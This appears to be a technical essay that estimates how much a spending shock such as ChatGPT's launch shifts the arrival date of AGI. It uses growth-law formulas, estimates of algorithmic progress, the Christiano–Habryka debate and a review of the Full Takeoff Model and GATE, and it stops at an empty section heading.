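Each step is a judgement. Davidson and Houlden wanted to know whether progress would speed up after AI had taken over AI research, with the stock of compute fixed, which is a narrower question than the one a spending burst raises. Two of the downward steps apply only because compute is fixed, so a modeller of today's spending would leave them out. Their r is also λ × α / β, where α is the share of research input that comes from labour. With their central α of 0.5, λ/β would be 2.4 (own calculation). However, their measure of software counts each doubling of training efficiency as two doublings, which raises r.

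Still, the range fairly reflects how little anyone knows. A permanent 10% increase in research input eventually raises A by 4% at the low end of the range and by 41% at the high end (own calculation).

### Why λ and β are hard to separate

When research input and efficiency both grow exponentially, their growth rates determine only the ratio λ/β. The same rates could result from research effort having a strong effect while difficulty rises steeply, or a weak effect while difficulty rises gently.

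Productivity in the US economy is an extreme case. Erdil and colleagues had 67 yearly observations, but productivity and the number of researchers rose together so closely (a correlation of 0.974) that the data were only about as useful as three observations for separating λ from β. They estimated λ at 1.3 with a standard error of 0.8, and β at 5.4 with a standard error of 2.5. They could not rule out that λ was zero, which would mean that research had no effect. If λ is assumed to be positive, though, the estimate of r is about 0.25, with a standard error of only 0.06.

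Estimates from Stockfish are better because the amount of testing rose and fell while the program kept improving. Inputs to AI research have had no comparable rises and falls. A sudden change in research spending, with good measurements of efficiency before and after, would help modellers estimate the two numbers separately. Until such data exist, a modeller who knows r still has to guess which row of the earlier table applies.

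### What counts as research input

R combines people's work with the compute they use. In *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement*, Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues (2026) divide R into human researchers, experiment compute and the compute that runs AI models as research assistants. They measure R's growth as the average growth of these inputs, weighted by laboratories' spending on each.

The weights are inferred from how laboratories divide their spending. A laboratory that wants the most research for its money moves its budget between inputs until an extra dollar adds the same amount of research whichever input it buys. At that point, an input's share of spending equals the percentage by which R rises when the laboratory uses 1% more of that input. If laboratories misjudge what their inputs are worth, the shares reflect only what the laboratories believe those inputs are worth.

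Cunningham and colleagues cite a 2024 estimate by Cottier and colleagues that researchers' pay made up about a third of the cost of developing a model. They also report that staff numbers at leading laboratories have grown two- to threefold a year and the total stock of AI chips about 3.3-fold. If staff grow 2.5-fold a year and experiment compute grows as fast as the stock of chips, research input triples each year, with a weight of one third on staff and two thirds on compute (own calculation). Nobody outside the laboratories knows how much they spend on running AI assistants.

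Cunningham and colleagues adjust for changes in wages and compute prices by subtracting price growth from spending growth. If spending rises by 10% and prices by 5%, R rises by about 5%.

A weighted average works for small changes. A burst of money can change the mix of inputs sharply, because laboratories can add chips faster than researchers. What happens then depends on the elasticity of substitution, σ. The usual formula is

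R = [γ × X^((σ−1)/σ) + (1−γ) × L^((σ−1)/σ)]^(σ/(σ−1))

where X is experiment compute, L is labour and γ sets the weight on compute. If σ is 1, the formula becomes R = X^γ × L^(1−γ). If σ is close to zero, research needs compute and people in fixed proportions, and extra chips are useless without extra researchers. Suppose a laboratory multiplies its experiment compute by ten and hires nobody, with equal weights and both inputs starting at 1. R then rises 4.6-fold if σ is 2.58, 3.2-fold if σ is 1, and not at all if σ is zero (own calculation).

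### Can compute replace researchers?

Whitfill and Wu (2025), in *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?*, estimated σ from the behaviour of four AI laboratories (OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic and DeepSeek). Between 2014 and 2024, compute became far cheaper relative to researchers' wages. If laboratories can easily replace people with compute, they should have shifted heavily towards compute as it got cheaper. Whitfill and Wu compared the ratio of compute to staff with the ratio of wages to compute prices, using 27 observations, each covering one firm in one year. They found a σ of 2.58 (standard error 0.34), which suggests that compute is a good replacement for people.

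They then measured compute as the number of experiments a laboratory can run at close to full scale, which is research compute divided by the compute of the largest training runs. This may be the more useful quantity, because an experiment that was informative when the largest models were small may teach researchers little about today's models. With this measure, σ was −0.10, with a standard error of 0.18. The theory does not allow negative values, but the estimate is statistically indistinguishable from zero, and a value of zero would mean that researchers and large experiments are useful only in combination.

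The answers conflict because a single operation became much cheaper, while training runs grew so quickly that an experiment close to their size became more expensive, even relative to wages. Over the same period, laboratories devoted a growing share of their budgets to compute. If compute is priced per operation, they bought more of it as it got cheaper, which suggests that it can replace other inputs. If it is priced by the large experiment, they spent a growing share on it even as it got more expensive, which suggests that it has no good replacement.

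The available data don't show which version is right. Whitfill and Wu had no figures for research compute, so they used a 2024 news report about OpenAI to assume that it was one third of training compute at every firm in every year. This assumption makes the number of near-frontier experiments constant, and they acknowledge that the second estimate could be badly wrong as a result. The one-third figure is also in doubt, because the researcher Josh You estimated that 90% of OpenAI's research and development compute in 2024 went to experiments and 10% to final training runs, which would make research compute nine times training compute. Cunningham and colleagues, a group that includes Whitfill and Wu, call the findings inconclusive.

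The two versions imply very different effects from a burst of spending. Suppose a launch lets a laboratory double both its largest training run and its research compute. In the first version, R rises substantially. In the second, the extra research compute adds nothing to R, because each near-frontier experiment now needs twice as much compute and the laboratory can run only as many as before.

Douglas and Verstyuk (2025), in *Progress in Artificial Intelligence and its Determinants*, give labour a much larger role. They assume a σ of 1 and weights of 0.20 on computing and 0.80 on labour, based on the share of income that US research and development organisations spend on pay. They use these weights to explain why AI papers and patents doubled only about every ten years while computing power doubled about every two. With a weight of 0.20, five doublings of computing power produce one doubling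 of output.

Douglas and Verstyuk's 0.80 is probably too high for a modern AI laboratory. It comes from research organisations in general, few of which spend as heavily on computing. The outputs Douglas and Verstyuk explain are papers, patents and benchmark results. Benchmark results doubled every two and a half to three years, growing much faster than papers or patents. They also assume that AI research used a constant share of US computing, although they note that Nvidia's revenue rose from 3% to 18% of US investment in computer equipment between 2010 and 2022.

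The effect of experiment compute on R depends heavily on its weight. With a weight of 0.20, 10% more experiment compute raises R by about 2%. With a weight of two thirds, it raises R by 6.6% (own calculation). *Forecasting AI Time Horizon Under Compute Slowdowns* treats experiment compute as the only input, which implies that R rises by 10%.

### Algorithms that pay off only at scale

So far A has depended only on research. In practice it can also depend on the size of the training run, because some innovations save a larger share of the compute in large runs than in small ones.

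Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues (2025), in *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI*, looked for the innovations behind a previously estimated 22,000-fold gain in language models' efficiency between 2012 and 2023. They trained small models, changed one component at a time and measured how much each change raised or lowered the compute needed. Most components saved less than half the compute. Together, the changes they tested made training 7.9 times more efficient, less than the 21.7 times predicted by multiplying their separate gains. Even with generous allowances for untested changes, they could explain less than a 100-fold improvement in small models.

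They attributed most of the remainder to the transformer, the design behind today's language models, which came into use in 2017. As compute increases, a transformer's errors fall faster than those of its main predecessor, the long short-term memory network (LSTM), so its advantage grows. In their experiments, the transformer needed 7.9 times less compute than the LSTM to reach a modest level of accuracy and 29 times less to reach a better one. Extrapolating to the large training runs of 2023, they estimated a 352-fold gain from the first transformers. A later correction to how developers divide compute between model size and training data added another 3.7-fold gain at that scale, and everything else added 2.6-fold.

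The total is about 3,360-fold. The two innovations whose benefits depend on scale account for 88% of it, measured in doublings. *Algorithmic progress in language models* (2024), the source of the 22,000-fold estimate, attributed only about 20% of the gains to the transformer. It treated the transformer's advantage as a fixed multiple of about seven.

Gundlach and colleagues argue that much of what looks like a steady stream of discoveries comes from applying two old ones to ever larger training runs. Their evidence is that measured progress depends on the baseline. A modern transformer trained with more compute each year appears to become about 63% more efficient annually when compared with an LSTM, but the same series of models shows no progress after an initial twofold gain when compared with an ordinary transformer.

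Less spending would therefore have meant less measured algorithmic progress, even with the same researchers and ideas. Training compute for notable models grew about 4.1-fold a year. Combined with an efficiency gain of 63% a year, this implies that a training run with a tenth of the compute would have shown a gain over LSTMs about 2.2 times smaller (own calculation). A counterfactual simulation that lowers compute (C) but leaves algorithmic efficiency (A) unchanged omits this effect.

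Less compute might also have delayed the discoveries. Innovations that help only at large scale look unimpressive in small experiments, and some may even make small models worse. A laboratory that couldn't run large tests might have abandoned such innovations.

The evidence for this is thin. The largest models in these experiments had 29 million parameters, and Epoch AI points out that the results for 2023 depend on extrapolating the trend by about five orders of magnitude. Gundlach and colleagues found that the two scale-dependent innovations still explained most of the gains when they made the difference between the two trends 25% larger or smaller. But they ran no experiments on training data and did not study improvements after 2023.

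Better data could explain more of the gains in efficiency than better model design. Epoch AI notes that GPT-2 and DeepSeek-V3, released almost six years apart, have fairly similar designs. It doubts that the differences could explain a millionfold gain in efficiency, which is what tenfold progress a year would imply. Developers now filter their data heavily and train models on text written by other models. DistilBERT, an early example, learned from a larger model and kept 97% of that model's abilities with 3% of the training compute. Yet some studies that try to exclude models trained this way still find very fast progress. If better data is the main source of efficiency, a laboratory can raise A by buying data, and the law should count that spending as research input.

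### How fast algorithms are improving

Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025) estimate in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* that the training compute needed for a given level of capability falls about sixfold a year. They first used scores on 38 benchmarks to place 179 models on a single capability scale. To separate the effect of algorithms from that of compute, they looked at three generations of Meta's Llama models. Models within each generation differ in size but share the same algorithms and data, so differences in their capability show the effect of extra compute. They attributed the improvement that compute could not explain to algorithms.

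The estimated improvement differs considerably across the three generations, at fivefold, fourfold and twentyfold a year. The full uncertainty range runs from no improvement to 50-fold. The method also assumes that algorithmic improvements help equally at every scale, which Gundlach and colleagues dispute.

Another problem is that earlier studies assumed every laboratory had equally good algorithms at any given time. If the laboratories with the most compute also have the best algorithms, such a study can mistake the effect of one for the effect of the other. Epoch AI says that correcting for this could reduce one of its own estimates by as much as a factor of nine. Its newsletter still gives a personal best guess of tenfold progress a year, including improvements after the main training run.

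The table shows the value of r that each rate would imply if research input tripled each year. Cunningham and colleagues used this method with the threefold estimate and got an r of 1.

*Yearly improvement in algorithmic efficiency, and the r it implies if research input triples each year (last column: own calculation, except for the value of 1)*

| Estimate | Central rate | Range | Implied r |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
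| Gundlach and colleagues, 2012–2023 | 2.1-fold | not given | 0.7 |
| *Algorithmic progress in language models* | 3-fold | 1.5 to 64 | 1.0 |
| Ho and colleagues | 6-fold | 1 to 50 | 1.6 |
| Epoch AI, best guess | 10-fold | 2 to 50 | 2.1 |

In *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (December 2026), Anthropic's chief science officer, Jared Kaplan, wrote that algorithmic progress has dominated recent growth in model capabilities. Most of Anthropic's 2026 Claude models used fewer than 10²⁶ operations in training, and outside estimates of their training compute had typically been too high. In Ho and colleagues' data, algorithms account for a little over half of the yearly gain in capability (own calculation). *My picture of the present in AI* suggests a share of 60% to 80%.

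Kaplan's account is evidence against scale being the main cause of the latest gains, since algorithms that help only in larger training runs can't contribute much if the runs are barely growing. Epoch AI had made a similar point about the previous year and thought better data was a more likely cause. If Kaplan is right, money still matters, but mainly by funding AI research, for which he called compute "perhaps the most important resource."

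The implied values of r have two weaknesses, even with higher estimates of progress. First, dividing growth rates attributes all growth in A to research, including gains from larger training runs, so r may be too high. Second, research input may be growing faster than threefold a year. Cunningham and colleagues quote OpenAI's statement in July 2026 that the share of its research compute running AI coding assistants had grown 100-fold in six months. If research input now grows fivefold a year, sixfold progress gives an r of 1.1 instead of 1.6 (own calculation). However, 1.1 could be too low, because algorithms take time to improve after a sudden increase in research.

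## Calculating the shift by hand, with ChatGPT as the example

Uncertainty about r makes forecasts hard, but r has almost no effect on the date shift if an event permanently raises all inputs by the same percentage. If the extra money stops after a year, the shift depends mostly on whether later spending is set by the date or by what AI can already do. Each case has a simple formula (own calculations from the semi-endogenous growth law). ChatGPT is a convenient test because two people who disagreed about its launch each estimated how many weeks it had taken off the time to AGI.

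### If spending stays higher

Suppose an event permanently raises every input, from training compute to research staff, by a fraction d. Without the event, inputs at time t are I₀ × e^(gt). Here g is the continuous growth rate, which is the natural logarithm of the yearly growth factor, or 0.92 for 2.5-fold growth. With the event, inputs are

(1 + d) × I₀ × e^(gt) = I₀ × e^(g(t + τ)), where τ = ln(1 + d) / g

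The right-hand side is the old path evaluated τ years ahead, so on any given day the industry now has the inputs it would otherwise have had τ years later.

Training compute gains this lead as soon as a larger run is complete. Algorithms take longer, but in the end algorithmic efficiency is higher by a factor of (1 + d)^r. It grows at a rate of r × g, so its lead in time is r × ln(1 + d) / (r × g), and r cancels. High returns make the extra research more productive, but they also make algorithms improve faster in the baseline run, so the larger gain is worth the same number of days. Both parts of effective compute end up with the same lead:

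**date shift = ln(1 + d) / g**

*Date shift in days after a lasting increase in all inputs (own calculation)*

| Yearly growth of inputs | 2% more | 5% more | 20% more |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| 2.5-fold | 8 | 19 | 73 |
| 4-fold | 5 | 13 | 48 |
| 5-fold | 4 | 11 | 41 |

A single entry is easy to check, because inputs that grow 2.5-fold a year grow 5% in 19 days. A stricter check is to solve the growth law exactly for an event five years before the milestone. With λ and β both at 0.5, a 5% increase then gives a shift of 18.5 days. This is slightly less than 19 because algorithms haven't quite finished responding after five years. Setting β to 0.25 or 1 changes the shift only to 18.1 or 18.8 days. λ matters a little more because it controls how long the algorithms take to respond. With r kept at 1, the shift is 16.4 days if λ is 0.25 and 19.3 days if λ is 1 (own calculation).

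The growth rates in the table measure different things. Sales of AI computing power have grown 2.5-fold a year since 2024. Epoch AI's *Training compute of frontier AI models* reports that the compute used to train notable models grows about fourfold a year. For the largest language models, Epoch AI's *Trends in AI* (2026) reports that training compute has grown fivefold a year since 2020, while the cost of training has grown only 3.5-fold a year.

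A modeller should divide by the growth rate of compute, even though the event is a change in spending. At a given date, 5% more money buys about 5% more compute (if prices don't react), and the shift is the time the industry would otherwise have taken to reach that amount of compute. Dividing by the growth in cost would give 14 days for the largest language models instead of 11 (own calculation). The modeller should also use the growth rate around the arrival date, because the same percentage lead equals more days if growth slows between the event and the milestone.

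### If spending returns to its old path

A pulse raises research input by a fraction d for w years, centred on a date s. By the milestone date T, which comes after s, few of the extra chips are still running, so the pulse helps almost entirely through the algorithmic progress it produced.

One can rearrange the growth law to show algorithmic efficiency as the result of all past research:

A^β = β × θ × ∫ R^λ dt

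Each year of research adds R^λ to the total. While it lasts, the pulse raises this contribution by a fraction of about λ × d, so it adds λ × d × w years' worth of research at the pace of date s. By date T, growth in research input has made the total rise e^(λg(T−s)) times as fast as at date s, so the pulse saves only λ × d × w × e^(−λg(T−s)) years of research at the later pace.

This saving applies to algorithms. If they contribute a share a of the growth in effective compute, the rest of the growth gets no help, and the result is

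**date shift = a × λ × d × w × e^(−λg(T−s))**

A 5% pulse that lasts one year, five years before arrival, shifts the arrival date by about 11 hours if λ is 0.5, inputs grow 2.5-fold a year and algorithms contribute half of the growth in effective compute. In this case, λ × d × w is 0.5 × 0.05 × 1 = 0.025 years, or 9.1 days. Multiplying by the exponential factor of 0.10 gives 0.92 days, and halving that for the algorithms' share gives 0.46 days. Solving the growth law exactly gives the same figures to two digits. If inputs grew fourfold a year instead, the shift would be about three hours (own calculation).

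β has no effect here either, but λ has a surprising one. Before multiplying by the algorithms' share, the shift in this example is 1.5 days if λ is 0.25, and only 0.2 days if λ is 1. A high λ makes the pulse itself more productive. It also makes the much larger research budgets of later years more productive, and over five years this matters more.

### If spending follows capability

So far, the research budget has followed a fixed calendar path, apart from the event. Suppose instead that investors, customers and new researchers respond only to what AI can already do. Progress then depends on the level of effective compute and on nothing else:

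dE/dt = f(E)

The date does not appear in this equation, so two runs follow the same path after reaching the same level of E, even if one reaches it nine days earlier. The earlier run therefore stays nine days ahead.

The pulse from the previous example makes research about 2.5% faster for a year, so at the end of that year algorithms are 2.5% of a year ahead. The shift is

**date shift = λ × d × w**

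which is about 9 days, whether the milestone comes one year later or twenty. If algorithms contribute only half of the growth in effective compute, and the pulse speeds up nothing else, the shift is 4.6 days (own calculation).

The two versions of the pulse differ by a factor of ten because of what happens once the extra money is gone. If budgets follow the calendar, researchers have better algorithms than they would have had, but no more money. They reach harder problems sooner than in the baseline run and have a smaller budget for them, so they progress more slowly than baseline researchers do on the same problems. Their lead is multiplied by e^(−λg) each year, which in this example means it shrinks by 37% a year and halves every 18 months. If budgets follow capability, budgets rise with the better algorithms, and researchers keep their whole lead.

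Growth in research input probably follows both the calendar and AI capability. Revenue depends on what AI can do, but chip designers, power companies and universities work to schedules that an AI laboratory's progress changes only slowly. The table includes a case in which half of the growth follows each.

*Date shift in days from a 5% pulse lasting one year, if all progress comes from algorithms (own calculation; λ = 0.5, inputs grow 2.5-fold a year)*

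| Years from pulse to milestone | Budgets follow the calendar | Half and half | Budgets follow capability |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| 1 | 5.8 | 7.3 | 9.1 |
| 3 | 2.3 | 4.6 | 9.1 |
| 5 | 0.9 | 2.9 | 9.1 |
| 10 | 0.1 | 0.9 | 9.1 |

The choice makes little difference for a milestone a year away, but about a hundredfold difference for one ten years away. The lead could even grow if investment elasticity is high, meaning that better AI attracts more extra investment than is needed to keep up the pace.

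### What Christiano and Habryka estimated

Two months after ChatGPT launched, Christiano defended his work on human feedback in *Thoughts on the Impact of RLHF Research* (2023). Oliver Habryka, who runs LessWrong, the forum that published it, disagreed in the comments. He estimated that ChatGPT alone was equivalent to about $10 billion of investment in AI capabilities research, because it had set off a race between Google and Microsoft and raised OpenAI's valuation.

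Christiano at first thought this unreasonable. In his view, ChatGPT drew so much attention because people had underestimated language models, and they would have noticed their mistake soon anyway, probably when OpenAI released GPT-4. He thought it would make more sense to ask how many dollars had been invested earlier than they otherwise would have been, and how much earlier. He also pointed to many other factors that had affected investment, such as Google's leadership and the invention of the transformer. He thought that if each got as much credit as Habryka was giving ChatGPT, their effects would add up to far more than the actual variation in AI investment.

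Christiano later corrected this last argument in Habryka's favour. The variances of independent causes add up, and a variance is the square of an effect's typical size. So if investment varies with a standard deviation of $100 billion, a hundred independent causes could each move it by $10 billion.

Much of the disagreement disappeared when Christiano asked how much AI investment there was in total. Habryka guessed $200 billion to $500 billion for 2023, with about $100 billion going to start-ups and other new organisations and the rest spent inside companies such as Google and Microsoft. He thought the total might vary by 50% from year to year, and that about half of this variation, or $50 billion to $125 billion, depended on which products took off. ChatGPT would need to account for 8% to 20% of that amount to have added $10 billion. Christiano had not realised that Habryka was counting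 so broadly. Against the total, $10 billion is an increase of 2% to 5%, which Christiano said he would probably be happy to agree with.

He then estimated that a 2% to 5% increase in total investment might bring AGI forward by one to two weeks. If the increase lasted only a year, he guessed less than a week. He guessed that releasing ChatGPT brought AGI forward by one to four weeks in total, though he said he hadn't thought about it much.

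Habryka's own figure was 8 to 16 weeks. He expected much of the new money to go directly towards AGI, and thought this made it three to five times as effective at speeding up AGI as other AI investment. He also expected it to attract further investment, and saw a small chance that ChatGPT had made an enormous difference to competition between companies.

### Which assumptions reproduce these numbers

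Christiano said his answer depended on how fast investment was growing, how much of that growth would have happened regardless, diminishing returns, and the importance of human capital. In the formulas, the first three correspond closely to g, the choice between budgets that follow the calendar and budgets that follow capability, and λ, respectively.

The formula for a lasting increase gives his estimate of one to two weeks. With fourfold growth, 2% to 5% more investment brings arrival forward by 5 to 13 days, and with threefold growth, by 7 to 16 days. The table works backward from each estimate to the lasting increase it requires.

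*Lasting increase in all inputs needed to reproduce estimates from the comments on *Thoughts on the impact of RLHF research* (last two columns: own calculation)*

| Estimate | Date shift | At 2.5-fold growth | At fourfold growth |
|---|---|---:|---:|
| Christiano, for 2–5% more investment | 1–2 weeks | 1.8–3.6% | 2.7–5.5% |
| Christiano, for the ChatGPT release | 1–4 weeks | 1.8–7.3% | 2.7–11% |
| Habryka, for ChatGPT | 8–16 weeks | 15–32% | 24–53% |

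For a single-year increase of 2% to 5%, five years before AGI, the pulse formula gives a shift of about 4 to 11 hours if budgets follow the calendar and algorithms contribute half of all progress. If budgets follow capability instead, it gives two to five days. Both ranges are under Christiano's limit of a week, so we can't tell from the limit which assumption he had in mind. The only case that exceeds the limit is a 5% pulse when budgets follow capability and all progress comes from algorithms, which gives nine days.

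In a footnote to *Thoughts on the impact of RLHF research*, Christiano also guessed that his own work at OpenAI from 2017 to 2020 had sped up AI progress by a few tenths of a percent during that period, and had perhaps cut a few days from the time to powerful AI. An increase of 0.3% over four years is 4.4 days (own calculation), so his estimate assumes that a head start keeps nearly its full length until powerful AI arrives. If budgets followed the calendar, with λ at 0.5 and 2.5-fold growth, only about an hour of the 4.4 days would be left after ten years.

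A shift of four weeks, Christiano's upper limit, would take a somewhat larger event than the one he and Habryka had agreed on, though he mentioned that ChatGPT had accelerated AI in other ways. After reports that ChatGPT was the fastest-growing consumer product in history, Habryka raised his estimate of its impact by 50%. That would raise the $10 billion to $15 billion, or 3% to 7.5% of the total. At 2.5-fold growth, the shift would then be 12 to 29 days (own calculation).

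Habryka's multiplier alone does not quite produce 8 to 16 weeks. Multiplying 2% by three and 5% by five gives 6% to 25%. This moves the date by 3 to 13 weeks at 2.5-fold growth and by 2 to 8 weeks at fourfold growth (own calculation). The rest has to come from the race between companies and the further investment he expected.

The multiplier also has an upper limit, because he guessed that a dollar spent on AI applications speeds up AGI a tenth as much as a dollar spent directly on AGI research. If a share f of ordinary AI investment goes to AGI research, the average dollar has 0.1 + 0.9f times the effect of a dollar of pure AGI research. New money can therefore be at most 1 / (0.1 + 0.9f) times as effective as the average. A multiplier of five requires f to be below 11%, and a multiplier of three requires f to be below 26% (own calculation). Such low shares are plausible for a total as broad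 as $200 billion to $500 billion in 2023.

They may not stay plausible, because OpenAI and Anthropic have been adding compute faster than the world as a whole, according to Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute*, and the top laboratories may hold a much larger share of the total within a few years. If half of all AI investment went to AGI research, the multiplier could be at most 1.8 (own calculation). Habryka's multiplier also doesn't account for differences in growth rates. Investment aimed at AGI may be growing faster than other AI investment, in which case each percentage point of extra spending would shift the arrival date by fewer days. If that investment grew fivefold a year, as frontier training compute does, increases of 6% to 25% would shift the date by 2 to 7 weeks.

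Another commenter thought Habryka's total was much too high. If each of four big technology companies invested $50 billion in 2023, the commenter calculated, each would have to hire about 55,000 people, when the companies employed only 100,000 to 200,000. The commenter guessed about $50 billion for the major companies together. This lower total implies a larger effect, because the same extra spending is a larger share of it. An extra $10 billion would be a 20% increase, and if it lasted it would move the date by ten weeks at 2.5-fold growth (own calculation). That is within Habryka's range without any multiplier. Because the effect depends on the total, an estimate of the extra dollars is of little use until people agree on what the total is.

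Later chip sales are another way to compare the two estimates. Epoch AI found that additions to computing capacity grew about sixfold in 2023, after the releases of ChatGPT and GPT-4, with Nvidia's new H100 leading sales. Suppose they would otherwise have grown 2.5-fold that year, as they have since. Sales from then on would have been 2.4 times lower, and if the other inputs had been lower in the same proportion, the whole surge would account for a shift of about 50 weeks. Christiano's estimate corresponds to giving ChatGPT permanent credit for 2% to 8% of the surge, and Habryka's to giving it 16% to 32% (own calculation). Habryka's share doesn't look too high for the best-known product of the period, but it requires assuming that this part of the surge would never have happened without ChatGPT.

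### Does an earlier product mean an earlier milestone?

Christiano's main objection was that much of the investment would have come anyway, just later. In a related 2023 dispute that addressed this point directly, a critic of AI companies argued that competition from Anthropic had caused OpenAI to release ChatGPT and GPT-4 early, and that this had brought advanced AI three to five months closer. The critic thought that releasing a product some months early brings advanced AI closer by at least that many months, because money and talent also arrive sooner and AI then helps speed up its own development.

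The reply was that this is a big leap. If OpenAI had held ChatGPT back for a few months, research would have continued, and the companies that mattered most already had enough money to work at close to full speed. GPT-4 would have been just as impressive and could have earned just as much. If investors respond to the best AI they can see, investment would have caught up as soon as GPT-4 came out, and the timing of ChatGPT would have mattered little. If instead the rush of money and people was limited only by the time since the first big success, an earlier success would make everything happen earlier. The person who replied expected the truth to be somewhere in between.

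The formula for a lasting increase can be extended to the case that suits the critic best. Suppose inputs grow at a rate g₀ before the product appears and at a faster rate g₁ from then on. Releasing the product N months earlier replaces N months of slow growth with fast growth, which raises the logarithm of all later inputs by (g₁ − g₀) × N. Dividing by the new growth rate gives

**date shift = N × (1 − g₀ / g₁)**

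If inputs double every year before the release and quadruple every year afterwards, releasing the product a year early makes inputs twice as high as they would otherwise have been. At fourfold growth, doubling takes six months, so the milestone arrives six months sooner (own calculation). This matches Christiano's rough guess that if AI looks a year more advanced, powerful AI arrives half a year earlier. The shift equals N only if g₀ is zero, meaning inputs would not have grown without the product.

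The compounding the critic describes does not raise this limit. If every later investment and discovery happens three months earlier, so does the milestone. The milestone would move by more than three months only if the early release gave the industry more money or better researchers than it would otherwise have had at the same level of capability.

GPT-4 came out about 15 weeks after ChatGPT. If people would have started paying attention to AI then anyway, N is 15 weeks, and doubling before the launch followed by fourfold growth would give a shift of about seven and a half weeks. But chip sales growth fell back after 2023, so the surge looks more like a single jump than a lasting change in the growth rate. If the entire surge had started 15 weeks later, sales would have lagged for a time and then caught up, so ChatGPT would in effect have caused a pulse of about 28% that lasted roughly a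 year. With λ at 0.5 and all progress coming from algorithms, that pulse gives a shift of about seven weeks if budgets follow capability, or about five days if budgets follow the calendar and AGI comes five years later (own calculation).

Even the seven-week figure holds only if chips and researchers respond to a launch without delay and the launch of ChatGPT triggered the whole surge. Christiano's estimate of one to four weeks is below that figure, while Habryka's 8 to 16 weeks starts just above it and ends a week beyond the full 15. Habryka's range is defensible only if ChatGPT changed something that GPT-4 would not have changed a few months later. He thought it had, by pushing Google and Microsoft into a race. He was also more worried about the number of companies competing to build AGI than about how many weeks sooner it would arrive, and Christiano agreed that new entrants might matter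 more than the date.

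## Running a spending shock through three full models

The hand formulas treat AI progress as one quantity that grows at a steady rate. The Full Takeoff Model, *GATE* and the AI Futures Model track chips, research, automation and spending separately, so a user can trace an extra $10 billion from one to the next. Nobody appears to have published runs of any of these models with and without a small, one-time spending shock. All three could probably be used for this, but only with some adaptation, because their designers built them to forecast dates and growth rather than to measure the effect of single events.

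### The Full Takeoff Model

This model has three production functions, one for goods and services, one for hardware research and one for software research. Each combines capital, labour and effective compute, and AI takes over a growing share of the tasks. According to *Description of the Full Takeoff Model*, the three outputs determine how much capital, computing power and automation the next time step starts with. Labour and general productivity follow paths that the user sets in advance.

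*What a Compute-Centric Framework Says About Takeoff Speeds* (Davidson, 2023) sets the milestones with two parameters. The first is the training requirement, the effective compute needed to train an AI that can do all cognitive tasks. The second is the gap, the factor by which that requirement exceeds the effective compute needed to train an AI that can do only 20% of them. Davidson's best guess for the gap is 10,000, though anything from ten to a hundred million seemed plausible. If the full requirement is 10³⁶ FLOP, a gap of 10,000 puts the 20% milestone at 10³² FLOP. In Davidson's best-guess run, AI goes from the 20% milestone to the 100% milestone in about five years.

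Reaching these milestones takes computing power to run AI as well as to train it. The *Takeoff speeds report* defines a task as one AI can "readily automate" only if there is also the computing power to run enough copies to replace every worker doing it. An event that increased spending only on chips for running AI could therefore bring full automation closer without enlarging any training run.

The user has to decide how to split an extra $10 billion among spending on the largest training run, hardware research and software research. Epoch AI's *An Interactive Model of AI Takeoff Speeds* lets users enter parameters on a website, and the code, *Full Takeoff Model*, reads them from a spreadsheet. The spending parameters are starting values and growth rates, so increasing one either raises the level of spending or makes it grow faster. To simulate a one-year burst, the user would have to edit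 the code to multiply one year's spending by, say, 1.05 and then return to the original path. Epoch AI labels the code a work in progress that needs cleaning up.

Later spending does not respond to the pulse until wake-up, when AI can automate 6% of tasks. If the pulse has put AI nine days ahead by then, wake-up and the faster spending growth that follows it both come nine days earlier. The earlier formula for an early product release, N × (1 − g₀ / g₁), gives the resulting lead in each kind of spending. The lead is the full nine days for the largest run's share of the world's computing, which was not growing before wake-up. It is about six days for hardware research but only two for software research, where spending growth speeds up much less (own calculation).

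Davidson lists several things the model leaves out, including training data and the delay between developing an AI and deploying it. Leaving out the delay matters most when an event comes shortly before the milestone. In the simulation the money starts to help almost at once, so the model will tend to overstate the shift.

### GATE

*GATE* has three modules. The AI development module turns investment into effective compute, and the automation module turns effective compute into the share of tasks that AI can do. The economic module turns human and AI labour into output for the planner to divide. By default, the model runs in one-year steps.

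The model treats all training as one continuous run, so compute from a pulse stays in the total permanently. Real developers start again when they train a new model from scratch, but this makes very little difference for distant milestones. If the total grows tenfold a year, compute that added 5% to it adds only 0.005% three years later (own calculation).

Epoch AI's documentation sets the default requirement for full automation at 10³⁶·⁵ effective FLOP, based on Cotra's biological anchors. Developers can meet part of this requirement by letting a model do more computation each time someone uses it. By default, this reduces the training compute needed by a factor of about 300, to 10³⁴ effective FLOP. The training run starts at 5 × 10²⁵ in 2025, so it must grow 200-million-fold. Software efficiency can improve at most 10,000-fold, so hardware has to supply a factor of at least 20,000 (own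 calculation). Epoch AI calls the limit on software highly speculative, so a user who expects money to have its effect mainly through research has reason to test a higher limit.

Users of *GATE* cannot enter a spending increase, because the model's planner chooses all spending. They can set initial investment in computing, which is $200 billion a year by default, but the planner does not have to keep to it. In the default run described in the announcement of *GATE*, the planner immediately puts 20% of world output into AI, or nearly $20 trillion a year. An extra $10 billion is 0.05% of that. Epoch AI acknowledges that simulated investment in the early years can look quite different from today's, since the planner seeks the best possible path.

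A user of the website could instead raise the initial stock of computing power, treating the event as extra chips that already exist when the simulation begins. The size of the increase is easy to get badly wrong. At list price, $10 billion buys 10²⁸ FLOP a year, which would double the model's default stock. If the planner made the same purchase on top of $200 billion of other orders, adjustment costs would reduce the increase to about 2% (own calculation).

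Another problem with editing the code is that the planner has perfect foresight. If a programmer gave it an extra $10 billion in 2028, it would start rearranging its spending in 2025. Simulating a product launch that surprises investors therefore needs a different method, most of which *GATE* already contains. For the research wedge, Epoch AI freezes the plan made under the mistaken assumption and then runs the economy forward under the true rules. Someone with access to the code could freeze the baseline plan in the same way, add 5% to one year's spending on chips and run the economy forward again. That would give the date shift with no response from investors. To include a response, the programmer would solve for a new plan starting in the year of the event, with the extra chips already in the stock.

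Even then, the extra chips would not help researchers run experiments. The AI researcher Ryan Greenblatt pointed out in a review that the model does not cover how much compute goes to experiments rather than to training and use. The model's input to software research is money, so AI speeds up that research only indirectly, by making the world richer and giving the planner more to spend.

The planner also stands in for every company at once, so *GATE* cannot represent the race between companies that Habryka emphasised.

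### The AI Futures Model

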